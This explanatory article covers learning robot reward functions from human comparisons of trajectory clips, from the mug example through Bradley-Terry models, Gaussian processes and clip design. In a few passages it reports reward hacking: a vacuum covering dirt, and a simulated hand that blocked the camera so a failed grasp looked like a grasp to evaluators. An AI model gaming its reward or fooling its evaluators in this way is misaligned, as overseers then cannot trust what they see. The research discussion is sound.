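# Learning robot reward functions from human comparisons of trajectory videos, and the link to inverse reinforcement learning

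## Robot rewards and why people are asked to compare trajectories

Preference-based reward learning specifies a robot's task through human judgements. A person watches two short videos of the robot and says which is better, or which is safer. A computer program fits a reward function to many such answers. This function assigns a number to whatever the robot does, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers then train the robot, or plan its movements, to score well on this function. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports experiments that range from driving simulations to home robots and lower-body exoskeletons. The method is most closely related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations of the task.

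### A robot arm, a mug and a seated person

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug across a table, past a person sitting there. The *state* at any moment is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug and the person. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, from lifting the mug to setting it down. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

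The reward function gives each state and action a number, and the sum of those numbers along a trajectory is the *return*. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search, largely by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return. They use the expected return because the same policy can lead to different trajectories. For example, a motor may respond a little late, or the person may lean forward. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, where the current state and action are assumed to predict the next state as well as the full history would. Many versions also give later rewards less weight, but the mug example does not.

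Suppose the seated person cares about two things. The arm should be quick, and it should keep its distance. Each second costs one point, and each second within 30 cm of the person costs a further *w* points, so the return is

R = −(seconds taken) − *w* × (seconds within 30 cm of the person).

The duration and the time spent close to the person are *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory. The weight *w* is the number of seconds of delay the person would accept to avoid one second of closeness. Trajectory A goes straight across, while trajectory B takes a detour.

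| Trajectory | Seconds taken | Seconds within 30 cm | Return if *w* = 1 | Return if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | −8 | −10 |
| B | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

The direct route is better when *w* = 1, and the detour is better when *w* = 2. The ranking flips at *w* = 1.5 because the detour takes three seconds longer but includes two fewer seconds at close range. In this example, the true value is either 1 or 2, and the learning program starts with no information about which. If an engineer trains the arm on the wrong value, it will take the wrong route, and more training will not correct the mistake, because reinforcement learning takes the reward as given.

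### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

An engineer could guess *w* and, with one weight and two routes, would easily notice a bad guess, but most tasks are harder to break down into weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but no sensor measures whether a table is clean or an egg is scrambled. A simple formula that roughly captures the aim often leads to behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy anyone.

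OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their formula multiplied the speed of the body's backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the power at its joints and its backward travel, with coefficients of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. These coefficients don't follow from the definition of a backflip. The robot did flip, but the researchers called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour.

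This anecdote covers a single task, and the people who judged the elegance had built the winning method. The one-hour figure also excludes the work of building the learning system and the roughly 70 hours of simulated practice that ran in the background. Still, specialists in reinforcement learning spent two hours writing a formula for a movement that anyone can recognise, and the result was mediocre.

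Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give four reasons why reward functions are hard to design, including reward hacking and reward shaping. In reward hacking, the robot collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Reward shaping is difficult because a reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the robot towards it during training, and these purposes conflict. A robot arm rewarded only for delivering a mug may never happen to deliver one, but if it is rewarded for being near the delivery spot, it may just hover there.

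An outcome that should never happen seems to call for a reward of minus infinity, which standard algorithms cannot handle, so the designer has to pick a finite number. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues point to a study of medical treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60. It is hard to justify −60 over −600, yet the choice can change which treatments rank best.

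The last source is the trade-off between objectives, set by *w*. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so engineers train the robot under several values, judge the resulting behaviour, and choose a value on that basis. Preference-based reward learning formalises this process and lets people other than the engineer do the judging. It helps most with trade-offs and arbitrary numbers. It does not eliminate reward hacking, because a fitted reward function also has gaps that a robot can exploit. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training to prevent this.

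### Showing, scoring and judging

If the reward is hard to write, a person could show the robot what to do and leave IRL to work out the reward. This works when the person can produce good behaviour, which is often doubtful with robots. The operator usually has to steer by remote control, which for an arm with many joints means coordinating many movements at once. Christiano and colleagues also mention robots whose bodies are very unlike a human's. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, mention aggressive driving manoeuvres, which few people could perform on request.

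Lack of skill is only part of the problem with demonstrations. Bıyık cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, so even a flawless recording of their driving would teach the car the wrong preferences. In the mug example, someone moving the arm with an awkward controller might take twelve seconds and drift close to the seated person, so the demonstration would reflect the controller as much as the operator's wishes.

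A person could also watch the robot and give each trajectory a score. Sadigh and colleagues regard this as hard too, and some evidence from outside robotics supports them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Scoring typically took people longer than comparing, and comparisons derived from their scores very often contained more errors than comparisons they made directly. Based on this, the paper suggests that people do not compare two things by first scoring each in their heads.

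Comparisons are not always better than scores, however. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) finds that comparisons give the better estimate only when their error per answer is low enough relative to that of scores. This threshold does not depend on the number of questions or answers, so the paper recommends trying a few of each and measuring the error. The same test can be run for a new robot task. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people "in some domains" and about as useful as scores for learning what people wanted.

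Comparing two trajectories requires little of a person. The seated person can watch A and B and pick B without ever having thought about *w*. If that choice is reliable, *w* is above 1.5, so it must be 2, since the only candidates are 1 and 2.

Most problems have far more than two candidates, and the limited information in each comparison then becomes a drawback. Bıyık points out that a demonstration records an action for every state along the way, while a comparison yields one choice between two whole trajectories. People may not find the overall process easier, either. Bıyık ran a user study of DemPref, a method that begins with demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. Participants rated the resulting robot as better at the task than one trained by standard IRL, and they preferred DemPref as a training method, but the study found no evidence that they thought it easier to use. Because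 DemPref asks for both kinds of input, the study provides little evidence about comparisons alone.

### The process from clips to policy

Training usually begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. The software records the robot, most often a simulated one, running this policy and cuts pairs of short clips from the recordings. A person picks the better clip in each pair. The software then adjusts the reward function to predict those picks as well as possible, giving the chosen clips higher returns than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning improves the policy against this reward function, and the person then compares clips of the new behaviour. Later rounds of comparison are needed because the first clips show little except flailing, and preferences between them give almost no information about how to tell a good backflip from a poor one.

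### Early work, 2011 to 2017

The idea developed in swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots work together. Writing a reward for a single robot is difficult because the goal is set for the whole swarm. Demonstrating the behavior is no easier, since a person can hardly take the place of one robot among many and often does not know what each one should do. But a person can still tell whether the swarm did better in one run than in the previous one.

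*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) built a method on that observation. The robot runs a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. Without any knowledge of the task, the program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. It then weights the clusters so that better-ranked runs get higher totals, and searches for a new policy with a high total, adding a bonus for behaviour unlike what the expert has already seen.

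Akrour and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had eight short-range infrared sensors, so all places far from a wall looked alike to it. The expert was also simulated, by a short program that ranked runs higher if they got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Unlike a person's, its judgments could not become inconsistent or suffer from fatigue. The robot reached the goal after the expert had seen 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly, without a fitted estimate. The estimate reduced the number by screening out unpromising policies before the expert saw them.

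Three lines of work followed in 2012, and they differed in what a program should learn from the answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, still estimated the worth of a whole trajectory and added a rule for choosing which policy to show next. They compared the method with IRL on a simulated cancer treatment and on the mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. A program again supplied the preferences. IRL started with an expert's trajectory and found the best policy in the second round on the cancer problem and after about seven rounds on the mountain car. APRIL started without one and caught up after about 15 rankings on both problems.

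Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, argued that whole runs are long and hard to take in, so they used pairs of short clips that begin from the same state. They assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would have done, so their program recovers a policy without forming a reward function. On four standard simulated problems, with an automated expert, the method learned effectively, and choosing the pairs carefully could be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

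Numerical rewards rank all trajectories in a single order, but human preferences may not, because one trajectory can be faster and another gentler with no fact about which is better overall. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore developed a formal framework that requires only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Under this framework, one policy is better than another if, for any given trajectory, the first policy is at least as likely as the second to produce one that is as good or better. Their program learned to rank the actions available in each state.

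Researchers moved gradually from automated experts to people and from simulation to hardware. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran their approach on the e-puck, a small physical robot, with a human expert giving the preferences.

Two papers in 2017 set the pattern for much of the later work. Both fitted a reward function, which is practical because engineers can then use it with ordinary planning or reinforcement learning software. Sadigh and colleagues worked on simulated driving. Their program constructs each pair of trajectories from scratch, within the physical limits of the car, so that either answer rules out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. They tested it in simulation and then with real users.

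Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-chosen features with a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values, and trained simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Such a network needs many more comparisons. They reported gathering about a hundred times as many as Akrour and colleagues had, but using less than ten times as much human time, because each clip lasted only one or two seconds.

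## Showing clips to people and asking which is better or safer

People can only judge what the clips show. If a robot arm carrying a mug never comes near a seated person in any clip, people's answers can't reveal that closeness matters. The learned reward function therefore depends on where the clips come from, how long they last, what question people are asked about them and what the camera doesn't capture.

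### Where the clips come from

Most clips show the policy the robot is currently learning. In the simulated-robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of an untrained policy, and the rest used clips that the software recorded during training. Collecting such clips in simulation takes almost no extra computation, because reinforcement learning has to run the policy anyway, but on a physical robot an untrained policy can break things.

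Recordings of people operating the robot are safer to collect. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began three of their four real-robot tasks with 100 to 148 demonstrations and later added runs of the trained policy. The demonstrations varied in quality, which helps because people can express a preference only where two runs differ.

Pairs are also easier to judge if both clips show the same situation. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) trained four policies to steer a simulated wheeled robot past a stationary person by different routes, then showed people pairs of routes with the same start and goal. The researchers first removed every route that ended in a collision, so the answers give no direct evidence that collisions are bad, but the robot's hand-written reward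 already penalized them.

Sadigh and colleagues made their driving clips with an optimiser, which works when engineers have equations for how the car moves. Without such equations, a program can learn from recordings to predict the robot's movements and make clips from its predictions, so people can judge a crash without one having to happen.

### Clips from a learned simulator

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method of this kind called ReQueST. It begins with a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An optimiser then searches for the imaginary trajectory τ with the highest value of

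J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the dynamics model, J(τ) estimates how useful a person's judgement of it would be, and λ sets the weight given to realism.

ReQueST uses four criteria to find trajectories that are useful to label. It looks for trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and for trajectories unlike any the person has already judged. It also looks for those with the highest predicted reward, which the person may recognise as reward hacking, and those with the lowest, which show whether the model identifies danger correctly. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the software retrains the reward model, and the cycle repeats. Reddy and colleagues did not use pairwise comparisons, but noted that comparisons would also work.

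The clearest result for ReQueST comes from a simple navigation task in which a point moves around a square containing a goal and a trap. The point starts far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. When the clips came from actual runs in the training setting, the reward model never learned about the trap, and the final policy failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the policy never entered one.

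Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that ordinary runs would rarely reach the trap. They also set λ to zero, which let the optimiser put the point anywhere. In a car-racing video game, the opposite setting worked best, which allowed only clips that were possible under the dynamics model. A program supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not test whether people can make sense of imaginary clips.

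Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested that with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to eat three apples in a simulated 3D arena, which it saw in the first person. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide recordings for the dynamics model, while feedback on the imaginary clips took only 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the situation was at every moment, again without comparing pairs.

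The agent trained this way with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which led to more than 900 falls even in its best case. All the falls in its training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, while standard reinforcement learning got all three. The curves also didn't fully define the task, because they rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating the apple.

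Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies partly on people being able to see danger in advance. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so a person has few nearly unsafe states to mark.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that ReQueST's repeated optimisation is slow and keeps people waiting between rounds. In DROPJ, their successor to ReQueST, a person replaces the optimiser by driving a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and visiting unsafe states on purpose. The software cuts pairs of clips from this drive, and people compare them in a single session.

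In tests with real users on two car-racing games, this approach greatly reduced computation and sometimes improved the driving. Comparisons led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. However, the learned simulator for the harder game took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster. Kazantzidis and colleagues want the simulator's training recordings to include some real failures, perhaps staged with foam barriers or plastic cups, although Rahtz and colleagues had found that removing the unsafe recordings made no significant difference to safety. Neither team has tried its method on a physical robot.

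### Clip length and possible answers

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped train their reward model more per clip but less per frame. With single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this held, 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots, and people typically answered in three to five seconds.

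A short clip leaves out what came before and after. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. This suits running, where one second looks much like the next, but it suits a task with stages less well, because one clip may show a robot picking up a plate while the other shows it putting down a cup. Torne and colleagues therefore showed whole trajectories, but a person's answer about a long trajectory does not indicate which moment decided it.

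People also need a way to answer when they have no preference. Christiano and colleagues let them answer "tie" or "can't tell". The software recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pair if the person couldn't tell. A tie is evidence that the clips deserve similar returns, but "can't tell" only shows that the person couldn't judge them from the video. de Heuvel and colleagues required a choice between A and B, so some of their answers may be close to random. Torne and colleagues accepted "equivalent" as an answer but left it out of training, which wastes some evidence.

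### "Better" and "safer" are different questions

In the mug example, everyone should pick the detour, B, when asked which route is safer, and the direct route, A, when asked which is faster, so neither answer gives any information about *w*, the weight on closeness. Asking which route is better overall does, because B is better only if *w* is high enough. But the answers to that question are harder to interpret, since someone who picks A may not mind the closeness or may not have noticed it.

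Researchers sometimes combine several criteria in one question. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared clips of successful robot runs on a scale from −100 to 100. The instructions told them to consider whether the behaviour was reasonable, whether it was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. Participants preferred the new method's clips about 70% of the time, but we can't tell from this figure whether they thought those clips were safer.

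Instructions can also rank the criteria. For Ant, a simulated walking robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge first whether the robot was standing upright, and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. Ant learned better from these answers than from those of a program that compared clips by the task's actual reward, apparently because the instruction about standing upright helped shape the learned reward, much as a person does when writing a reward by hand.

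Kazantzidis and colleagues put safety first in a similar way. In the simplest version of their interface, people say whether each clip is safe and give a preference only if both are. If just one clip is safe, the software automatically records a preference for it, stronger than one between two safe clips. If neither is safe, it records a tie, so a car that brushes the grass counts the same as one that drives straight across it.

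Wording can even change how people judge the same clips when what they want stays the same. A person might judge a short clip by the rewards the robot collects in it, or by how close its decisions come to the best possible ones. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards one way of judging without changing what they wanted. Training people in the chosen way brought their answers closely into line with it. But when people applied the training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one way of judging, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

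### Letting people name their own criteria

Torne and colleagues ask annotators to compare runs on each criterion separately and can let them choose the criteria. In Freeform Preference Learning, an annotator watches two complete runs side by side, types in criteria such as speed or hygiene, and for each one picks the better run or marks the two as equivalent.

The researchers trained a single reward model on all these answers. It takes the camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" and outputs a score for that criterion. They built it from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, so that it could relate words like "fast" and "speed". They then attached the scores to every recorded run and trained the policy to reproduce each run's actions given its scores. An operator can later request high scores on particular criteria when running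 the policy.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with four tasks. Annotators made up their own criteria for the toast task, while the researchers fixed the criteria for the other three in advance. The table gives success rates for this method and two alternatives, one that learns from judgements of overall quality and one that imitates the demonstrations and the robot's successful runs.

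| Task | Separate criteria | Overall quality | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Move toast to a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

Freeform Preference Learning beat imitation, the best alternative, by 38 percentage points on average. The cube task inflates this lead somewhat, because the operator specified the bowl through the requested scores. The alternatives had no such input, so with three bowls they could do little better than chance. Without the cube task, the lead is still 33 points. Each method had only 20 attempts per task, so the individual figures are rough.

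The number of labels does not explain the lead. In the toast task, there were more than 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. The "overall quality" version trained on a similar number, 1,492, but succeeded in only 10% of its attempts. Overall judgements were hard to make in this task because one run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while the other might use the spatula but drop the toast.

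Annotators wrote 41 different labels for the toast task. Many were synonyms, and the researchers sorted them into six topics. Annotators could make several judgements from one viewing, so each label took only a little over half as long as an overall judgement. But at that rate, a pair with five labels would take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single overall judgement.

The two simulated tasks gave less uniform results. In a task that required putting objects into the correct containers in the correct order, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall judgements, a difference within the margin of error. The other task was to place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast runs to the left-hand peg but only slow ones to the right-hand peg. The method combined the speed of the fast runs with the correct destination, reaching the right-hand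 peg in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for training on overall judgements.

Torne and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human comparisons, that someone has to choose which scores to request, and that the policy works with a fixed set of criteria. Separate answers also don't settle trade-offs, as in the mug example, so an operator who wants both speed and care has to decide how much of each to request.

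### What a video hides

In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The algorithm optimised a reward based on what looked right to the evaluators, with no notion of deceiving them. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

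Force is even harder to see. The standard rewards for simulated robots penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty from their tasks because people watching the clips couldn't see torque. Similarly, a video of the arm holding the mug would not show how tightly it grips. Clips can also miss what happens out of frame. In a pendulum-balancing task, the instructions warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen.

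Small distances are also hard for people to judge. *RIFT* (2026) reports a study in which people compared simulated scenes that AI coding agents had rebuilt from photographs. Two raters agreed on which scene was the better reconstruction for 69% of 150 pairs, but on which was more ready for a robot to handle the objects for only 48%. On the second question, three pairs of raters agreed less often than chance would predict. The paper attributes this to people's difficulty in seeing gaps of less than a centimetre or telling whether a grasp would hold. The study used scenes rather than robot trajectories, but a person judging whether a gripper will clear a glass faces the same difficulty.

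Showing robot routes in virtual reality may help people compare them. De Heuvel and colleagues had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of routes once in virtual reality, once in video from above and once in first-person video. People felt more confident in virtual reality than with either kind of video, and reported a clearer sense of space than with first-person video. Their preferences also depended on the display, and so did the behaviour of policies trained on those preferences. The study cannot show that the virtual-reality answers were more accurate, because there was no correct answer to check them against.

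### Simulated and real errors

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers usually test new algorithms with simulated raters. The simplest kind always picks the clip with the higher return under the task's hand-written reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark whose simulated raters each depart from this rule in one way.

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
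|---|---|
| Noisy | Tends to pick the better clip, but errs more often when the two are close |
| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however obvious the answer |
| Short-sighted | Gives the end of the clip more weight, so that a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their returns are close |

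Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with perfect raters and with raters who skipped some comparisons or called some ties, but often poorly with raters who were noisy or made mistakes. On a difficult four-legged walking task, the raters who skipped or called ties were more useful than a perfect rater who always chose, which is a good reason to let people give those answers.

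Later work often uses higher error rates. *TREND* (2025) reverses 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses the B-Pref scheme to alter 16% or 28% of them, with the aim of making its simulated users more like real people. It also adds simulated users with different tastes. Both papers set the error rates by hand, so the rates do not show how often people err.

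Some studies have compared real and simulated raters. In the simulated-robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers usually ranged from half as efficient as a perfect program's to equally efficient, though on the Ant task they were more efficient. Each human result came from a single training run. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with a program's across seven simulated datasets. Most of this gap comes from one walking dataset, where the score was 91 with human answers and 108 with the program's. On another walking dataset, the score was about 7 points lower with human answers, and on the other five the two scores differed by less than 4 points.

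Results can be worse when the answers come from a crowd. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method tested mainly on synthetic answers. With crowd-sourced human answers, the method did badly on some tasks, probably because it assumes a single set of preferences and the crowd had several.

Agreement between raters also indicates how realistic the simulations are. If two people each picked the wrong clip 10% of the time, independently, they would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Both agreement rates in *RIFT* are well below this, although its raters could also declare a tie, which makes exact agreement less likely.

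Low agreement may reflect differences in what people want rather than carelessness. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) separates the two by asking the same person the same question more than once. Changes in one person's answers are noise, while stable differences between people are differences in taste. Its participants chose suitable robot actions from a list instead of comparing clips, but the same check would work for pairwise comparisons.

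## Turning choices into a reward function

People sometimes pick the clip with the lower return, so a program needs a rule for how likely each answer would be if a given reward function were correct. Most work on robots takes that rule from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons.

### From two returns to a probability

The usual version assumes that the reward is a single number that captures everything the person cares about. It also assumes that rewards add up over time, so a clip's return is the sum of the rewards at its time steps.

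Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength and set its chance of winning to its share of the two strengths combined. Returns can be negative, so reward learning uses exp(R) as the strength:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability of picking each clip depends only on the gap between their returns. With no gap, the person picks either clip with probability 0.5. With a gap of one point they pick the better clip with probability 0.73, and with a gap of three, 0.95. The third assumption is therefore that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The same exponential rule, applied to all possible trajectories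 instead of two, gives Boltzmann-rational choice, a common assumption in IRL.

In the mug example, if *w* = 2, the returns are −10 for the direct route A and −9 for the detour B, so the seated person picks B with probability 0.73. If *w* = 1, the returns are −8 and −9, and the probability of picking B is 0.27. The program starts by treating the two values of *w* as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the answer that came back, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. After one answer of B, the probability that *w* = 2 is

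(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

If answers were perfectly reliable, the first would have been enough. Under this model, a second answer of B raises the probability to 0.88 and a third raises it to 0.95, while an answer of A cancels out one answer of B.

These figures depend on how careful the person is. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) multiply the returns in the model by a rationality parameter β. With β = 3, one answer of B would already give 0.95. Many programs leave β out, because multiplying every reward by three has the same effect on the predicted answers as setting β = 3.

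### The loss function

The updates above also assume that the answers are independent once the reward is known, which is doubtful when one person sees the same pair three times. Someone who overlooked the arm's closeness the first time will probably overlook it again, and the program will count one oversight as three pieces of evidence.

Independence lets the program multiply the probabilities of all the answers to get the probability of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise, the *cross-entropy loss*:

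loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A)].

The sum runs over all pairs. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0, and the values are swapped if they chose B. For a tie, both are 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal. In the mug example, one answer of B adds 0.31 to the loss if *w* = 2 and 1.31 if *w* = 1, while a model that always predicts 50% adds 0.69. *Preference Comparisons*, from the documentation of the open-source library imitation, describes this as ordinary two-way classification with the difference in returns as the input, so standard training software can do the fitting.

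The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice. If two clips differ by ten points and the person clicks the lower-scoring one, that click adds 10 to the loss, as much as about 32 answers of B when *w* = 2. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some errors however obvious the answer is, so their model assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability of a wrong click then never falls below 5%, and the click adds at most about 3 to the loss.

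The assumption of a single reward is less plausible when several people's answers are pooled. In one of Lin and Brown's simulated tasks, some users wanted a low speed and others a high one, and the low-speed group supplied ten times as much data. The fitted reward model overrated the trajectories that the low-speed group liked. An engineer could not tell from the fitted reward alone that a second group existed.

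### Linear weights on given features

The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, as in the mug example. Because many sets of weights are possible, the program keeps a probability distribution over them, the *posterior*, which is proportional to the starting distribution times the probability of all the answers so far. The posterior usually has no simple formula, so programs draw samples from it, often by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each set of weights about in proportion to its probability. Sadigh and colleagues used a log-concave distribution, which has no separate peaks, and proved a bound on how many rounds their method needs.

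*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits three weights in this way, one for each of three costs accumulated over a drive. It constrains the weights to be positive and sum to one, samples the posterior by MCMC, and drives using the average of the samples. The system scores the passenger's emotions during each drive and assumes that they prefer the drive with the higher average score, so the passenger never compares drives directly. It also assumes that their preferences stay fixed, so the early data would be misleading if a nervous passenger relaxed after a week.

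A linear model has few numbers to learn, so it can be trained on few answers, but someone has to supply the right features. It also fails when the best value of a feature is in the middle of its range, such as a moderate speed, because a linear reward that rises with speed is always highest at the highest speed available.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to fix an incomplete list of features. They kept the hand-written features and added one computed by a neural network, which they trained on the same comparisons. In a driving simulation, the extra feature improved predictions of people's answers and produced different results for each user.

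### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can model the reward as a nonlinear function of the features. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The rewards of any set of trajectories follow a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly two rewards vary together, based on the distance between their features.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fitted a Gaussian process to comparisons. They assumed normally distributed noise in people's answers, which gives an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry one. They set the reward at one arbitrary point to zero, since comparisons depend only on differences in reward. The exact posterior is intractable, so they approximated it with a normal distribution centred at its peak.

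They tested the model by teaching a version of mini-golf to a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and an arm. Ten people each gave eight targets private scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward on those two features always puts the best shot near a corner of the range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person, then predicted that person's answers to five new ones.

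| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Rating of its best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The task suits the Gaussian process, and there were only fifty test answers. The middle row also shows that a flexible model predicted answers no better than a linear one unless the program chose its questions well.

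Gaussian processes still need features, and they work less well when there are many. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) added a test on a simulated swimming robot with ten features, which were its angles, velocities and torques averaged over time. When the simulated user's true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear model after 200 comparisons, though it was improving.

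In both kinds of model, the features can describe a whole trajectory. One example is a car's smallest distance to any other car, which is not a sum over time steps. A planner that compares complete trajectories can directly use a reward based on such features, but standard reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step.

### Neural networks that score each step

Christiano and colleagues used a neural network that takes the robot's observation and action at one time step and outputs a reward. They added these rewards over each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. Bıyık and colleagues wrote that neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. That estimate is too high for at least some tasks, since Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for each of their standard simulated-robot tasks.

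A large network can memorise so few answers, so Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data to check predictions. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. They also trained several networks on different random samples of the answers and averaged their rewards. The reward is uncertain where the networks disagree, so the group is a rough substitute for a posterior distribution over reward functions.

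Training does not determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the difference between the totals of two equally long clips unchanged. The software normalized the rewards to an average of zero before using them for reinforcement learning.

### One answer, many time steps

A person judges a whole clip, but the network has to score each step. Working out which steps deserve the praise or blame is called *credit assignment*, and the loss function helps little with it. The loss depends only on each clip's total reward, so each answer equally pushes up the reward at every step of the chosen clip and pushes down the reward at every step of the rejected one.

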